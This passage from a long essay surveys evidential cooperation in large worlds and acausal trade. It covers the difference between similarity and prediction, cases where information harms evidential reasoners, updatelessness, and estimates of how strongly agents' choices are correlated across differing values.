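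Cooperation between two copies of CliqueBot is stable only because each program checks that the other is identical and would defect if it weren't. Two programs that always cooperate are also identical when they meet, but either principal could profit by replacing her program with one that defects, since the other would still cooperate. CliqueBot is therefore not an implementation of the twin argument, which relies on similarity alone.

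The program that looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, the other does too" comes closer to combining the two routes, because that statement is also the main premise of the twin argument. The statement is true of a copy simply because the two are similar, and true of a different program only if that program responds in the right way, but the proof-seeking program cooperates in either case. ECL does not require such a proof, although a commenter on *Acausal normalcy* describes it as cooperation with those one can prove will cooperate if one does, and wonders whether it is exactly the same as cooperation through proofs. In Oesterheld's example with a billion agents, each became only one percentage point more likely to cooperate, and no proof about any of them was available.

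A more basic objection is that prediction has no clear boundary. Someone may be disposed to kindness because her ancestors kept meeting kind people, whose reasons for being kind were much the same as her present partner's. Her disposition then contains, in a sense, a prediction about her partner. The habits people use with strangers contain similar predictions. One could count everything settled before a certain moment as similarity and all later reasoning as prediction, but the choice of moment would be arbitrary.

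Defenders of the distinction answer that meeting kind people doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to be kind, since a selfish agent could take advantage of them. A kind agent's ancestors must have gained by being kind under some condition, for instance when they could expect kindness in return. If so, her disposition is correlated with her partner's because it tracks signs of the partner's kindness, and this counts as prediction however long ago the disposition evolved. The reply seems right about this case. It also shows that people can't tell which part of a dependence is d and which is r without knowing how the disposition arose, and often they won't know. That doesn't matter for an evidential reasoner with a single partner, because she needs only the sum of d and r.

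### Tests for telling them apart

The need for verification may not clearly separate the two routes. One suggested test is that a trader wants to verify that the other agent cooperates, while a participant in ECL doesn't. But distant traders never see what their partners do, so they can verify cooperation only by predicting it better. An agent who relies on similarity can also be wrong about it. A commenter on *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, which deals with language models, warns that other models may exploit a model that cooperates merely because it expects them to reason as it does.

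A trader therefore has to check whether the other agent would stop helping if she withheld her own help, while an agent who relies on similarity has to check whether the other is working through the same decision in the same way. In ECL, this second check can be much rougher, because a mistake about one agent among billions barely changes the average, whereas a trader with a single partner could lose everything she hoped to gain. The test now separates the two routes only by the kind of knowledge each requires, which also affects whether learning more about the other agent helps.

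Recursion is another suggested difference between the two routes. Agents who predict each other have to break a loop in which each prediction depends on the other, while agents who rely on similarity seem to avoid this. Critics answer that the loop comes back as soon as an agent uses the similarity to decide what to do. Suppose two people have always made the same choices, and one of them then hears of ECL and decides to cooperate because they are so alike. The other has never heard of ECL and so lacks this reason, which means the first person's choice is no longer much evidence of what the other will choose. To keep the correlation, she has to compare the outcome of her current reasoning with the outcome of the other's reasoning, when each takes the correlation into account. Finding a stable answer may be much like the mutual modelling that acausal traders do.

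This is a serious problem for loosely similar agents, and it means that Oesterheld's shortcut around mutual modelling isn't always available. But recursion doesn't distinguish the two routes, because each has cases without it. An exact copy in an identical situation will reason just as the player does, even about whether they match, so she can know that the copy will reach her conclusion before she has worked out what it is. In the route that models a particular agent, Parfit's driver has to predict only whether the traveller will pay. The traveller has nothing to predict, because by the time he decides, he already knows that he got the lift. Oesterheld notes that if one agent can observe what the other does, only the agent being observed needs a model of the other.

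The two routes differ most clearly in whether an agent could "cooperate" with an object that predicts nothing. An evidential reasoner could in principle do so with a rock. If she believed that a certain rock was more likely to fall in a useful direction when she chose to help a stranger, that would count in favour of helping. Such a belief would be very odd if she had no causal influence on the rock. A more plausible example is a sealed letter from her twin. The letter makes no predictions and can't respond to anything, but her choice is still evidence about what it says, because the twin who wrote it decided as she does. She can't trade with a rock or a letter, because trade requires a partner that represents her and acts differently depending on that representation.

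The test works less well for followers of FDT. They would dismiss the rock, as they dismiss the smoking lesion, but accept the letter, because the twin ran their decision procedure when writing it. In their view, a predictor's model and a twin both run that procedure, so they have more reason than evidentialists to call the two routes one mechanism.

Prediction also explains why races to commit first threaten trade but don't seem to arise in ECL. A trader can gain by committing early to harsh terms if the other side foresees the commitment and gives in. In ECL the agents are merely alike, so none of them foresees another's commitment and gives in to it, and one agent's harshness is evidence that the others are being equally harsh.

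A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* distinguishes using coordination that already exists from establishing it among agents who hadn't previously considered one another. A person's decisions at different times, and in different situations she might have faced, are already largely coordinated, and she can use this by choosing a single policy for all of them. Separate agents have to establish coordination, which they can do by each starting to let a shared computation guide its policy, much as the parties to a contract let the contract guide theirs. The commenter thinks "acausal trade" is a name for this process. This fits Oesterheld's remark that mirroring creates a correlation. It also fits the case of someone who has just heard of ECL, because she needs others to adopt the same reasoning, and her past resemblance to them doesn't guarantee that they will.

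## Whether knowing more about the other agent helps or hurts

A trader usually gains by knowing more about her partner. Better prediction on both sides makes d larger and helps each side distinguish a conditional cooperator from an agent that would help or refuse regardless. But an agent who relies on similarity can lose her whole reason to cooperate by learning more, because if she already knows what the others will do, she learns nothing new about them from her own choice.

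The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. But *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the theorem assumes the state of the world is independent of the agent's act. An evidential reasoner cooperates because she thinks the other player's choice isn't independent of hers, so the theorem doesn't rule out that more information could harm her.

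### The devious postal worker

Oesterheld illustrates the harm of knowing more with the twenty-player donation game, in which a cooperator gives each of the other nineteen players $2 and a defector gives herself $5. A player writes C, for cooperate, on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker tells her that he and his colleagues have read players' cards for years and can now predict the replies almost perfectly. He says that 18 of the other players will defect and one will cooperate, then hands back her card and a pen so that she can change her choice.

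An example with invented figures shows how this affects d. Before the conversation, she thinks each of the others is 75% likely to cooperate if she does and 25% likely to if she defects. The postal worker's forecast for each player is right 99% of the time.

| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a player now expected to defect will cooperate, if she cooperates | 75% | 2.9% |
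| The same chance, if she defects | 25% | 0.3% |
| Dependence (d) | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| Expected payoff from cooperating | $28.50 | about $3 |
| Expected payoff from defecting | $14.50 | about $7 |

Information *screens off* the dependence between two agents' choices if, once an agent has that information, her own choice gives no further evidence about the other's. The forecast here screens off almost all of the dependence. Cooperating still raises the number of other cooperators she expects, but only by half a player. That increase is worth $1 to her, and cooperating costs her $5. A less reliable forecast would leave more of the dependence. If it were right 90% of the time, d would be about 0.21, above this game's threshold of 0.13, and she should cooperate even after hearing that nearly everyone else will defect.

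The postal workers give all the players this kind of news, and each of them reasons as she does, which is why most defect. Even a player who is sure that all nineteen others will cooperate gains $5 by defecting, so she defects too. Any one player would benefit from being the only one to hear the forecast, but if they all hear it and all defect, each gets $5 instead of $38. Oesterheld sums this up by adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's: "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

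### How an agent decides and what it decides

Other kinds of information about an agent leave the dependence unchanged on average. Suppose a player in the standard game thinks her opponent is equally likely to be a twin who uses exactly her decision procedure or a stranger who cooperates half the time whatever she does. Then d is 0.5, and cooperating and defecting are both worth 1.5. If both players could find out which possibility is true, she would cooperate with the twin and get 2, or defect against the stranger and get 2 on average, so the discovery would be worth 0.5 to her. It would move d to either 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average would still be 0.5. The postal worker's forecast, by contrast, leaves d at 0.026 whether it predicts cooperation or defection.

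Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, proves the rule behind this difference. Let e be a piece of evidence that could turn out in several ways, and suppose that the agent's own choice tells her nothing about which way it will turn out. Then

d = Σ P(e) × d(e)

where d(e) is the dependence after she has seen e. Learning e may raise or lower d, but she can't expect it to do either. The postal worker's forecast breaks the condition, because it tracks the players' choices. A player who cooperates should expect better news than one who defects, so her choice is evidence about the forecast, and after she hears it that evidence has little left to add.

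Knowing *how* an agent decides is therefore different from knowing *what* it decides. In an example from Oesterheld, a perfect predictor tells someone that the hundredth digit of π is 7 if she raises her arm and 1 if she doesn't. Even if she knows a formula for π, she can still settle the digit, in the evidential sense, until she works it out. Similarly, a player can read all of her exact copy's code and still have a d of 1, as long as she hasn't found out what the code will do.

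With enough time and computing power, a reasoner that knows how another agent decides can work out what that agent will decide. A more capable reasoner therefore has more chances to screen off the dependence between the other agent's decision and its own.

Knowing the other agent's choice can also prevent cooperation between agents that use simulation. Suppose a player runs a perfect simulation of her opponent and sees it cooperate. She now gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and her choice is no longer evidence about anything that matters to her. If she maximises expected utility given what she knows, she defects. An opponent who foresees this also defects, and both get 1. FairBot avoids this outcome because it doesn't calculate expected utility. It cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, although the same proof would lead a utility maximiser to defect. FairBot's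 programmer fixed that response before the proof was found. A simulator can safely see its opponent's final output only if it has likewise settled beforehand how it will respond.

### Paying not to know

An evidential reasoner may pay to avoid information if she foresees that it will lead her to make a worse choice later. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player gives them $1. She knows that if she sees inside, she will take both boxes whatever is there, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. If the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT recommends paying, because her expected payoff is $11,000 if she looks and $989,999 if she pays not to look and then takes only the opaque box.

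Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", and this looks like an example. Isaacs and Levinstein are fairly lenient about it, because paying the dollar prevents a later choice that the player already regards as a mistake. If she could commit to taking one box, she would do that and look for free.

They think EDT does worse in a case with no later choice to protect. John's captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. They then flash a light twice, erasing his memory in between. Each flash is 90% likely to be red if he will be tortured and 10% likely if he won't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later flash is also red, and he is certain he would decide the same way each time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, it means a somewhat lower chance, because the light may be red only as a result of an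 earlier payment. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the payment only makes the light less informative. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the money. However, Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their calculation relies on a disputed view about how to update when you don't know where you are in a sequence of events. On a rival view, paying wouldn't lower his estimate at all.

### Acting as if the news had not arrived

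Oesterheld proposes updatelessness as the remedy for the postal worker's news. He compares the forecast to the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, where a policy of paying Omega $100 after tails is worth $4,950 before the toss. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following CDT or EDT refuse to pay after tails, though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Learning that the coin landed tails does the same kind of harm as hearing the forecast, but the news is about a coin rather than other players. It would not harm someone who had already committed to paying, or to cooperating, before it arrived.

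An updateless player gets the same protection without binding herself, because she still chooses using the probabilities she had before the forecast. If the players' policies are as closely linked as their acts were, the d that matters to her is still 0.5. A policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker says is worth $28.50, and a policy of always defecting is worth $14.50. If similar players also adopt the cooperative policy, the postal workers will mostly forecast cooperation.

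The policy can still cost a player money. If she learns that 18 others will defect and cooperates anyway, she expects about $3, when she could have had about $7 by defecting. She gives up about $4 because the policy is based on what she knew before she learned this.

Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* shows how large this cost can get. Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. Judged from before the toss, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying. After two years it has paid more than $10,000 for the benefit of a world where the coin landed the other way. Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, so that the agent pays for the benefit of a world that is mathematically impossible.

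Demski is more worried about learning. He imagines an agent that initially thinks it is equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World, where the lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update everywhere else. Even after the agent learns that it is on Earth, it refuses counterfactual muggings, because a policy of paying would have lost it the lizards' reward. Agents have to start by taking many strange worlds seriously, or they couldn't learn which one they are in, but an updateless agent may keep choosing actions for their benefits in worlds it has ruled out.

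*In defense of open minded UDT* discusses the essay, and a commenter there answers that for every world that rewards some policy, another may punish it. Demski concedes that he overstated the problem but doubts that everything cancels out. As a tentative compromise, he suggests an agent that eventually updates on each fact, so it would pay Omega for a while and then stop. But an agent that expects to start updating has a reason to prevent itself from doing so, and avoiding that kind of conflict was much of the appeal of updatelessness.

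### Which dependences to investigate

If only some information is harmful, an evidential reasoner might want to find out how strongly other agents' choices depend on hers. Finnveden works out when the reasoner should find this out, for agents who are alike but don't predict each other.

In symmetrical cases, knowing more about the other agent helps, as common sense suggests. Suppose two players can each pay $1 to send the other $3, which is worth doing if 3d is more than 1. A test would tell them whether d is 0.5 or 0.1, which they think are equally likely. Without the test, d averages 0.3 and sending loses 10 cents on average, so neither player sends. If both take the test and send only when d is 0.5, each gains 50 cents half the time. The test is therefore worth up to 25 cents to each of them.

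The results are stranger when the dependence runs only one way. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, each with a d of 0.5. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice gains nothing by sending money to Bob, since that is evidence only that Bob sends money to Carol. She should send it to Carol, because that is evidence that Bob sends money to her.

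Each d of 0.5 now means that the link is either perfect or nonexistent, with equal probability. Each agent can test any of the three links for 10 cents.

| Alice's policy | What she expects to spend | What she expects to receive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Carol without testing | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Test whether Bob's choice depends on hers, and send to Carol if it does | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
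| Test whether her choice depends on Carol's, and send to Carol if it does | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice's only reason to send money is that she may influence Bob, but she should investigate who can influence her. She should never investigate whom she can influence as an end in itself. If she checks whether she influences Bob, and Bob follows the corresponding policy, he checks whether he influences Carol and pays Alice only half as often. If Alice instead checks whether Carol influences her, Bob's corresponding policy is to check whether Alice influences him, so he finds the link and pays in exactly the cases where her choice made a difference.

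Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him. He doesn't expect it to hold where agents predict one another. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the player surely wants to know whether the predictor is accurate, just as a trader wants to know whether her partner is.

Some information can ruin a bargain even though it gives no evidence about anyone's choice. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from a deal in which whoever gets it helps the other. Once they learn who has it, the winner no longer has a reason to take part. Agents who foresee this may rush to commit before they learn too much.

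### Counting the same evidence twice

Paul Christiano has a separate argument for updatelessness, which applies to evidential reasoners who care impartially about what happens across a very large universe. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) responds to it. In Christiano's example, a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. Before the report, the statement seemed 50% likely. Someone then offers a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet has an expected loss of about $9.

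Suppose, though, that many copies of the bettor face the same choice, each with her own calculator, and that she cares equally about all their winnings. She first updates to 99%. She then reasons that if the statement is true, 99% of her copies have seen the same answer and will bet as she does, while if it is false only 1% have. Her expected total, divided by the number of copies, is

0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 ≈ $0.88

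so she takes the bet. She has used the calculator's reliability twice, once to form her belief and again to count her copies. If she keeps the original 50% and only counts copies, the result is a loss of about $4.50, and she refuses. Christiano concludes that altruists who follow EDT should choose by their prior probabilities, which makes them updateless. An altruist who accepted this would also judge her dependence on other agents as it stood before her observations, so that later news about their behaviour would no longer shrink it.

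DiGiovanni sees no principled objection to considering both how likely a world is and how many agents in it choose as one does. An agent who could commit before seeing any evidence would commit to refusing combinations of bets that are sure to lose, so she needn't be easy to exploit. He also finds it bizarre to adjust how one forms beliefs to suit one's decision theory and degree of altruism. This second point is a good defence of updating one's beliefs but a weaker defence of the bet, which leaves the copies poorer on average, as judged before the calculators gave their answers.

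### Whether the earlier standpoint has any authority

That criticism assumes that the earlier judgement should take precedence. DiGiovanni rejects this assumption in *Against dynamic consistency*. He follows the philosopher Brian Hedden in treating a person at two different times as two decision makers with the same values but different evidence, neither of whom has a privileged view of the situation.

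In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the earlier self wants the later self to leave the thousand dollars behind. The later self can see the million, and nothing she does will make it more likely to be there. If the earlier self can bind the later one, she should, but DiGiovanni argues that forming an intention isn't binding, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Defenders of updatelessness reply that leaving the thousand is still the policy that makes the most money. He answers that this is true only under the probabilities of someone who hasn't looked in the boxes, so the reply assumes what it is meant to prove. By the same reasoning, a player who hasn't bound herself before hearing the postal worker's forecast should defect.

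DiGiovanni accepts that it might be worth convincing oneself of updatelessness in advance, and that someone who could commit to paying in a counterfactual mugging should do so. He doesn't accept that someone "born into" the problem should pay. Most of what a person knows about herself and her species is like this second case, because she never had a chance to commit before learning it. This won't persuade someone who takes choosing by one's prior as a basic principle of rationality, and DiGiovanni admits that he can't show such a person to be wrong.

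Even an earlier self who could fully bind her successors might not make them updateless. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each build an agent to play a game in which either agent can pay $1 to give the other side $10. Each can build either an agent that always defects or an updateless agent, and any two updateless agents will almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob builds an updateless agent. If she builds one, it will pay the dollar, because if it pays, that is evidence that Bob's would too. But Alice's choice of which agent to build is not evidence about what Bob or his agent does, so she does better by building the defector. Finnveden concludes that an evidential reasoner would want her successor to help agents whose choices were linked to her own, rather than agents whose choices were linked to the successor's.

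He suspects that updateless agents would also decline to build updateless successors. Demski replies that one could rule this out by assuming that a later act has the same dependences as the earlier decision to bring it about. Finnveden thinks that is a lot to assume, because a person who programs an AI probably decides much as other people do, while the superintelligence that the AI becomes a thousand years later may decide much as other superintelligences do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results on when updateless agents would keep their decision theory.

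An evidential reasoner who rejects updatelessness can still take part in ECL, because she receives no forecasts of what agents beyond the observable universe will do. She knows only something about how they might decide. But she has also watched people on Earth respond to similar arguments, and if distant agents are like those people, she already has some evidence about what the agents will do. The more she trusts this evidence, the less further evidence her own choice gives her.

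## How strongly our choices are tied to others', and to whose

ECL gives an agent a reason to act differently only if its choices are evidence about the choices of agents with different goals. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, its influence on those agents had to be at least about a third of its influence on agents who share its goals. Nobody has measured this ratio, so estimates of it rest on arguments about why agents decide as they do.

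### Reasons that don't mention values

Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple rule for telling which choices are correlated, but thinks people have good intuitions about it. If Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it to stop the bleeding, we expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage his left arm rather than his right, because he presumably wants to stop the bleeding too. In general, doing something only for reason X is no evidence about what agents who don't know or care about X will do. For example, a player who cooperates for superrational reasons gets no evidence from that choice about whether nineteen opponents who all make fun of superrationality will cooperate.

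This principle rules out most possible partners, but it also suggests that agents with different values can cooperate, because the argument for ECL is the same whatever one values. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden describes a supporter of faction A who can spend money on a struggle for influence against faction B or on something both factions want. On a distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the same choice with the factions reversed. If A's supporter funds what both factions want, A loses a little influence on her planet. But her choice is evidence that B's supporter does the same, in which case A gains a little influence on the distant planet and there is more of what both factions want.

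Finnveden also gives a real example. Some people who plan for the very long term mainly want to bring about good futures, while others mainly want to prevent terrible ones. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes the case for cooperation between them more robust.

Oesterheld doubts some people's suspicion that only near copies of themselves decide as they do, because an agent can follow EDT with any values and with many different methods of assigning conditional probabilities.

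A more ambitious argument is that good reasoning converges. A civilisation needs sound ways of handling evidence to do advanced physics, whatever its goals. If ECL is correct, capable agents with very different goals might all discover that. But agents can only learn from results they observe. They can see the rewards of better predictions but never the help that distant cooperators give, so neither evolution nor experience can favour agents for obtaining that help. Agents would have to recognise by reflection alone that ECL is correct, and human decision theorists still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

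### One abstract choice

Even agents who reason alike may face very different options. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections*, are optimistic because they think all these agents also face the same abstract choice, which is whether to commit to doing their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they do ECL with. If many agents naturally think of this commitment, can make it and stand in much the same relation to it, then one agent making it is evidence that the others make it too, even if one has a lot of empty space and another has quarrelsome neighbours.

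Finnveden makes a similar proposal in *Asymmetric ECL*. An agent could decide to follow a procedure of looking for a joint policy under which every participant expects to do better than by pursuing its own values alone, and then doing its part. The procedure doesn't refer to anyone's particular situation, so one agent's decision to follow it is plausibly evidence about what agents in very different situations will decide.

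A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's essay calls the abstract choice a huge crux and isn't convinced by it. Sincerely intending to do something doesn't make one's future self do it. Suppose a woman resolves today to help other agents' values, and next year gets a chance to do so that would set back her own. If she can still refuse, she faces a new, concrete choice. Helping is then evidence that agents in similar concrete situations help, but only weak evidence about who made the abstract commitment a year earlier.

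She could try to bind herself more firmly, perhaps by spending her time among people with different values. The commenter would be wary of irreversibly changing one's values because of such an uncertain argument. An ideal agent could arrange to change back if the argument turned out to be confused, but people can't. Also, the more specific her method is, the less it resembles anything a distant civilisation would consider, so she loses the similarity that made the abstract choice attractive.

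This objection applies strongly to people, who can rarely make binding commitments. It applies less strongly to a machine that can rewrite its own goals, or to an updateless agent, which would still follow the policy that looked best earlier.

### Why shared values might matter more

DiGiovanni finds it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. He thinks people and early AI systems should doubt that ECL gives them a reason to act differently, and that advanced superintelligences probably should too.

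Values and decisions could be correlated because the same upbringing, culture or training shapes both. Values might also affect decisions directly. For example, someone who mainly wants to avoid doing harm may distrust all unusual arguments, including arguments for helping strangers.

Finnveden suggests another reason. An agent gets most of her evidence about how people respond to ECL from watching them, so her own choice adds little. But it may still be evidence about agents who are especially like her, and shared values may be part of that likeness.

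We can roughly estimate the size of this effect using Neal's way of calculating dependence. Suppose she has seen how 100 people in general responded to such arguments, but only ten who closely resemble her, and each group split evenly. If she started out thinking every rate of cooperation equally likely, d is about 0.01 between her choice and those of people in general, and 0.08 for those who resemble her. The first is about an eighth of the second, well below a third.

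Jim Buhler made a fuller case in a June 2023 essay that he says may not reflect his current views. He was certain that people should practise ECL in theory, but doubted that it gave them any reason to act differently. He argued that sharing EDT is not enough for one agent's choice to be evidence about another's, because the agents must have compatible decision theories, form beliefs from evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence.

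Buhler thinks people underestimate how hard these conditions are to meet. A woman called Alice might respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the status and voice of the person who tells her. Even two versions of her on different days might reach unrelated conclusions. He compares agents who decide alike to animals that look and behave alike. Close resemblance between animals usually comes from common ancestry, though unrelated species sometimes evolve it. Likewise, most agents who decide as Alice does probably have a history like hers, and so roughly her values.

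If some of them do have other values, Alice has to find out which values and how common each is. Buhler thinks she can't assume that these agents are typical of everyone who practises ECL, because they arrived at her way of deciding by some narrow path, and it would be surprising if every set of values were equally likely to lead there. She could try to simulate them, but the simulations would have to track tiny differences with large effects, and would probably use more resources than she could gain. If she guesses instead, he expects her to be a "sucker" who gives up something for values that none of her counterparts hold.

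The two parts of Buhler's argument about resemblance differ in force. If a change of mood can break the link between Alice's decision and her own a day later, it also weakens her link with other agents who share her values. In a large population, the ratio of her influence on those agents to her influence on agents with different values matters more than the size of either, so fragility alone doesn't count against cooperating. (Buhler also assumes, for simplicity, that two decisions are either linked or not, which leaves out weak links that could add up.) The argument from common origins does bear on the ratio, because it gives a reason to expect that agents who decide alike also tend to share values.

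Nguyen and Aldred think an agent's partners may have values roughly representative of some larger group, such as all civilisations that evolved. Buhler doubts this, and neither side has direct evidence. Treutlein has discussed a wager in favour of acting as if one's choices are linked to those of agents who aren't exact copies, since more is at stake if such links exist. This wager doesn't settle the disagreement because, as a commenter on one of Finnveden's essays points out, those agents may still share one's values, in which case one should keep promoting those values.

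### What different ratios would imply

Finnveden is quite uncertain, but estimates that his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his values. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, he guesses that the ratio for whole civilisations is about a third, and calls himself "pretty clueless" about it.

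That essay also works out how the ratio affects what an agent should care about. Let f be how much the agent already cares, on average, about another civilisation's values, where 1 means as much as about its own. Let R be its average influence on civilisations with different values, divided by its average influence on civilisations that share its values. If every civilisation faces a similar choice, one unit of benefit to a random civilisation is worth

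f + (1 − f) × R

units of benefit to the agent's own values. Finnveden gives himself a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations might share. Otherwise he expects complex values, and would care about the average civilisation's values 10% as much as his own. This makes f about 0.18.

| Ratio of influences (R) | Worth of one unit of benefit to a random civilisation | Compared with ignoring ECL |
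|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | The same |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.5 times as much |
| 1/3 | 0.45 | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 5.6 times as much |

Finnveden calls his inputs terrible and expects a better estimate to fall between 1.5 and 10 times. An agent that already cares a great deal about other civilisations would gain little from the adjustment, because f would be close to 1.

A low ratio is a bigger problem when two groups have to find an exchange that suits both. In an example from Finnveden, a huge number of agents want only paperclips, and each can make six staples with the resources it would need for one paperclip. A huge number of others want only staples, and each needs the same resources to make a paperclip as to make a staple. Each agent thinks its decision changes the chance that another agent cooperates by 20 percentage points if that agent is of its own kind, and by 10 if it is of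 the other kind.

Suppose the groups are equally large, and that for every paperclip a paperclip maker gives up to make six staples, a staple maker gives up k staples to make k paperclips. A paperclip maker's decision to take part then means 0.2 × 1 fewer paperclips for each agent of its kind and 0.1 × k more, so k has to be above 2 for its values to benefit. A staple maker's decision means 0.2 × k fewer staples for each agent of its kind and 0.1 × 6 more, so k has to be below 3. Both groups' values benefit if k is between 2 and 3.

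In general, some exchange of this kind works if the product of the two groups' ratios and the exchange's efficiency is more than 1. Here the product is 1/2 × 1/2 × 6, or 1.5. If both ratios were 1/3, it would be only 2/3, and no exchange would work. If both were 10%, the efficiency would have to be above 100, and here it is 6. The sizes of the groups don't matter, because a different k can make up for them.

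### Human choices and those of AI systems

Finnveden thinks human choices are less likely to be evidence about distant AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended than about aliens who evolved. Evolved aliens probably have minds more like ours and face decisions more like ours. Like us, a civilisation that hasn't yet built advanced AI has to decide how to build it, while an AI that has taken control has to decide what to do with everything around it.

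Finnveden would be surprised if ECL recommended giving a random AI's values more than half the weight of one's own. But he has not ruled out that, on reflection, he would find cooperating with such AIs as reasonable as cooperating with evolved civilisations.

Someone who follows EDT might think that few people do but many AI systems will. She could then expect her choice to be better evidence about the average AI than about the average person. This wouldn't necessarily make an exchange easier, because the AI systems could draw the same conclusion and expect little influence on people. The ratio would then be high for people like her but low for the AI systems.

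### Whether there is a fact to disagree about

These estimates all assume that there is a correct ratio, but there may not be one. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that have each other's code, but neither can work out what the other will do. Alice notices that their code has a similar structure and concludes that Bob will probably cooperate if she does and defect if she defects. She will do only one of these, so she can check only one of her two predictions. The other is about a situation that her code made mathematically impossible. Two reasoners could therefore agree on everything they can ever check and still disagree about d.

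Such a disagreement can prevent cooperation without proving anyone wrong. Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes Bob will match, but her methods of prediction lead her to expect that he would react badly, so she drops the idea. Bob, using his own methods, expects that he would have matched it. Since she never makes the commitment, nothing will correct her, and she may make the same judgement next time. Talking might not help, because if Alice announces that she will cooperate once Bob says a certain word, he still has to judge what her code would do if he said it.

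One proposal for resolving these disagreements is to test the methods behind the estimates. Suppose two researchers are considering whether to spend a little on making paperclips, hoping this would be evidence that a distant AI that wants paperclips will spend a little on human happiness. They disagree about how strong the evidence would be. Under this proposal, they should test their methods on many questions that, unlike this one, have checkable answers, and rely more on the methods that do well, rather than average their estimates or look for another act whose effect they agree about.

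Ideally, the two researchers would pool their methods from the beginning and test them together on everything either has observed. The model for this is *logical induction*, a theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty in which many trading rules bet on statements and the more successful ones gain influence. The researchers have to trust that methods that work on questions they can check also work on questions they can't. They also have to stop before working out what the distant AI does, since knowing that would screen off the dependence.

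The person who raised this problem sees only about a 20% chance that it would stop superintelligences from coordinating, because he expects their methods to largely converge. The problem also doesn't make evidential reasoning incoherent, since agents following EDT use their own probabilities anyway. It mainly affects what agents can expect of one another. If the staple makers thought they influenced paperclip makers by only 2 percentage points instead of 10, the product in Finnveden's example would fall from 1.5 to 0.3. No exchange would then suit both groups, even if the paperclip makers' own estimates stayed the same.

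### Agents who might do the opposite

Cooperating could do harm if it made some agents less likely to cooperate, but Oesterheld thinks this is implausible for most agents. Suppose someone believes that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about ECL cooperate, and then learns that one randomly chosen agent does. She would naturally raise her estimate a little, whereas a negative dependence would require her to lower it. A few eccentric agents may reason as she does and then reverse the conclusion, but Oesterheld sees no reason why evolution would make them common.

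An agent might try to become such a contrarian, hoping that its defection would go with everyone else's cooperation. But it would have to find out what the others do to do the opposite, and it would have to cooperate whenever they defected. If its choices were already linked to theirs, its decision to become a contrarian would be evidence that they were becoming contrarians too.

There is a mathematical limit too. Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The *covariance* of two agents' choices is positive if they tend to match and negative if they tend to differ. If both agents cooperate with probability p, it equals p(1 − p)d. Oesterheld states that among n agents the average covariance between pairs can't be below

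−1 / (4(n − 1))

although it can be as high as 1/4. Three agents are enough to see why. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match, so the three can't all be opposites. The limit for three agents is −1/8.

The general result follows because the variance of the number of cooperators can't be negative. This variance is the sum of the n agents' own variances, each at most 1/4, and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The covariances must therefore sum to at least −n/4, and dividing by the number of pairs gives the limit. If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's cooperation can lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, however many agents there are, but can raise it by as much as n − 1.

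The limit applies only to averages, so it need not hold for an unusual agent. If 999 agents always match each other and one always does the opposite, that one has a d of −1 with every other agent. Oesterheld acknowledges that an agent needs some reason to think it isn't unusual in this way.

The limit also permits a pattern that would be disastrous for ECL. Suppose half the agents hold one set of values and half hold another, and each agent matches everyone on its own side and does the opposite of everyone on the other. The average covariance can then equal the limit. An agent that cooperated would expect its own side to give up resources and the other side to give nothing back. This pattern weakens as the number of sides grows. With a hundred equal groups that each act as one, the average d between groups can't be below about −0.01. But even a d of zero between groups removes the reason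 to cooperate.

Oesterheld suggests that agents unsure of the covariances should act as if the positive ones dominate, because their choices matter far more in that case. He adds that the argument depends on the probabilities they assign to the possible covariances, and may not work at all.

Refusing to cooperate would not protect someone who fears that her cooperation encourages others to help values opposed to her own. If cooperation among distant agents were bad for her values, it would be good for the opposed ones, and agents with those values would have no reason to stop when she did. She would still suffer the harm and would lose the benefits of cooperating.

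### What would count as evidence

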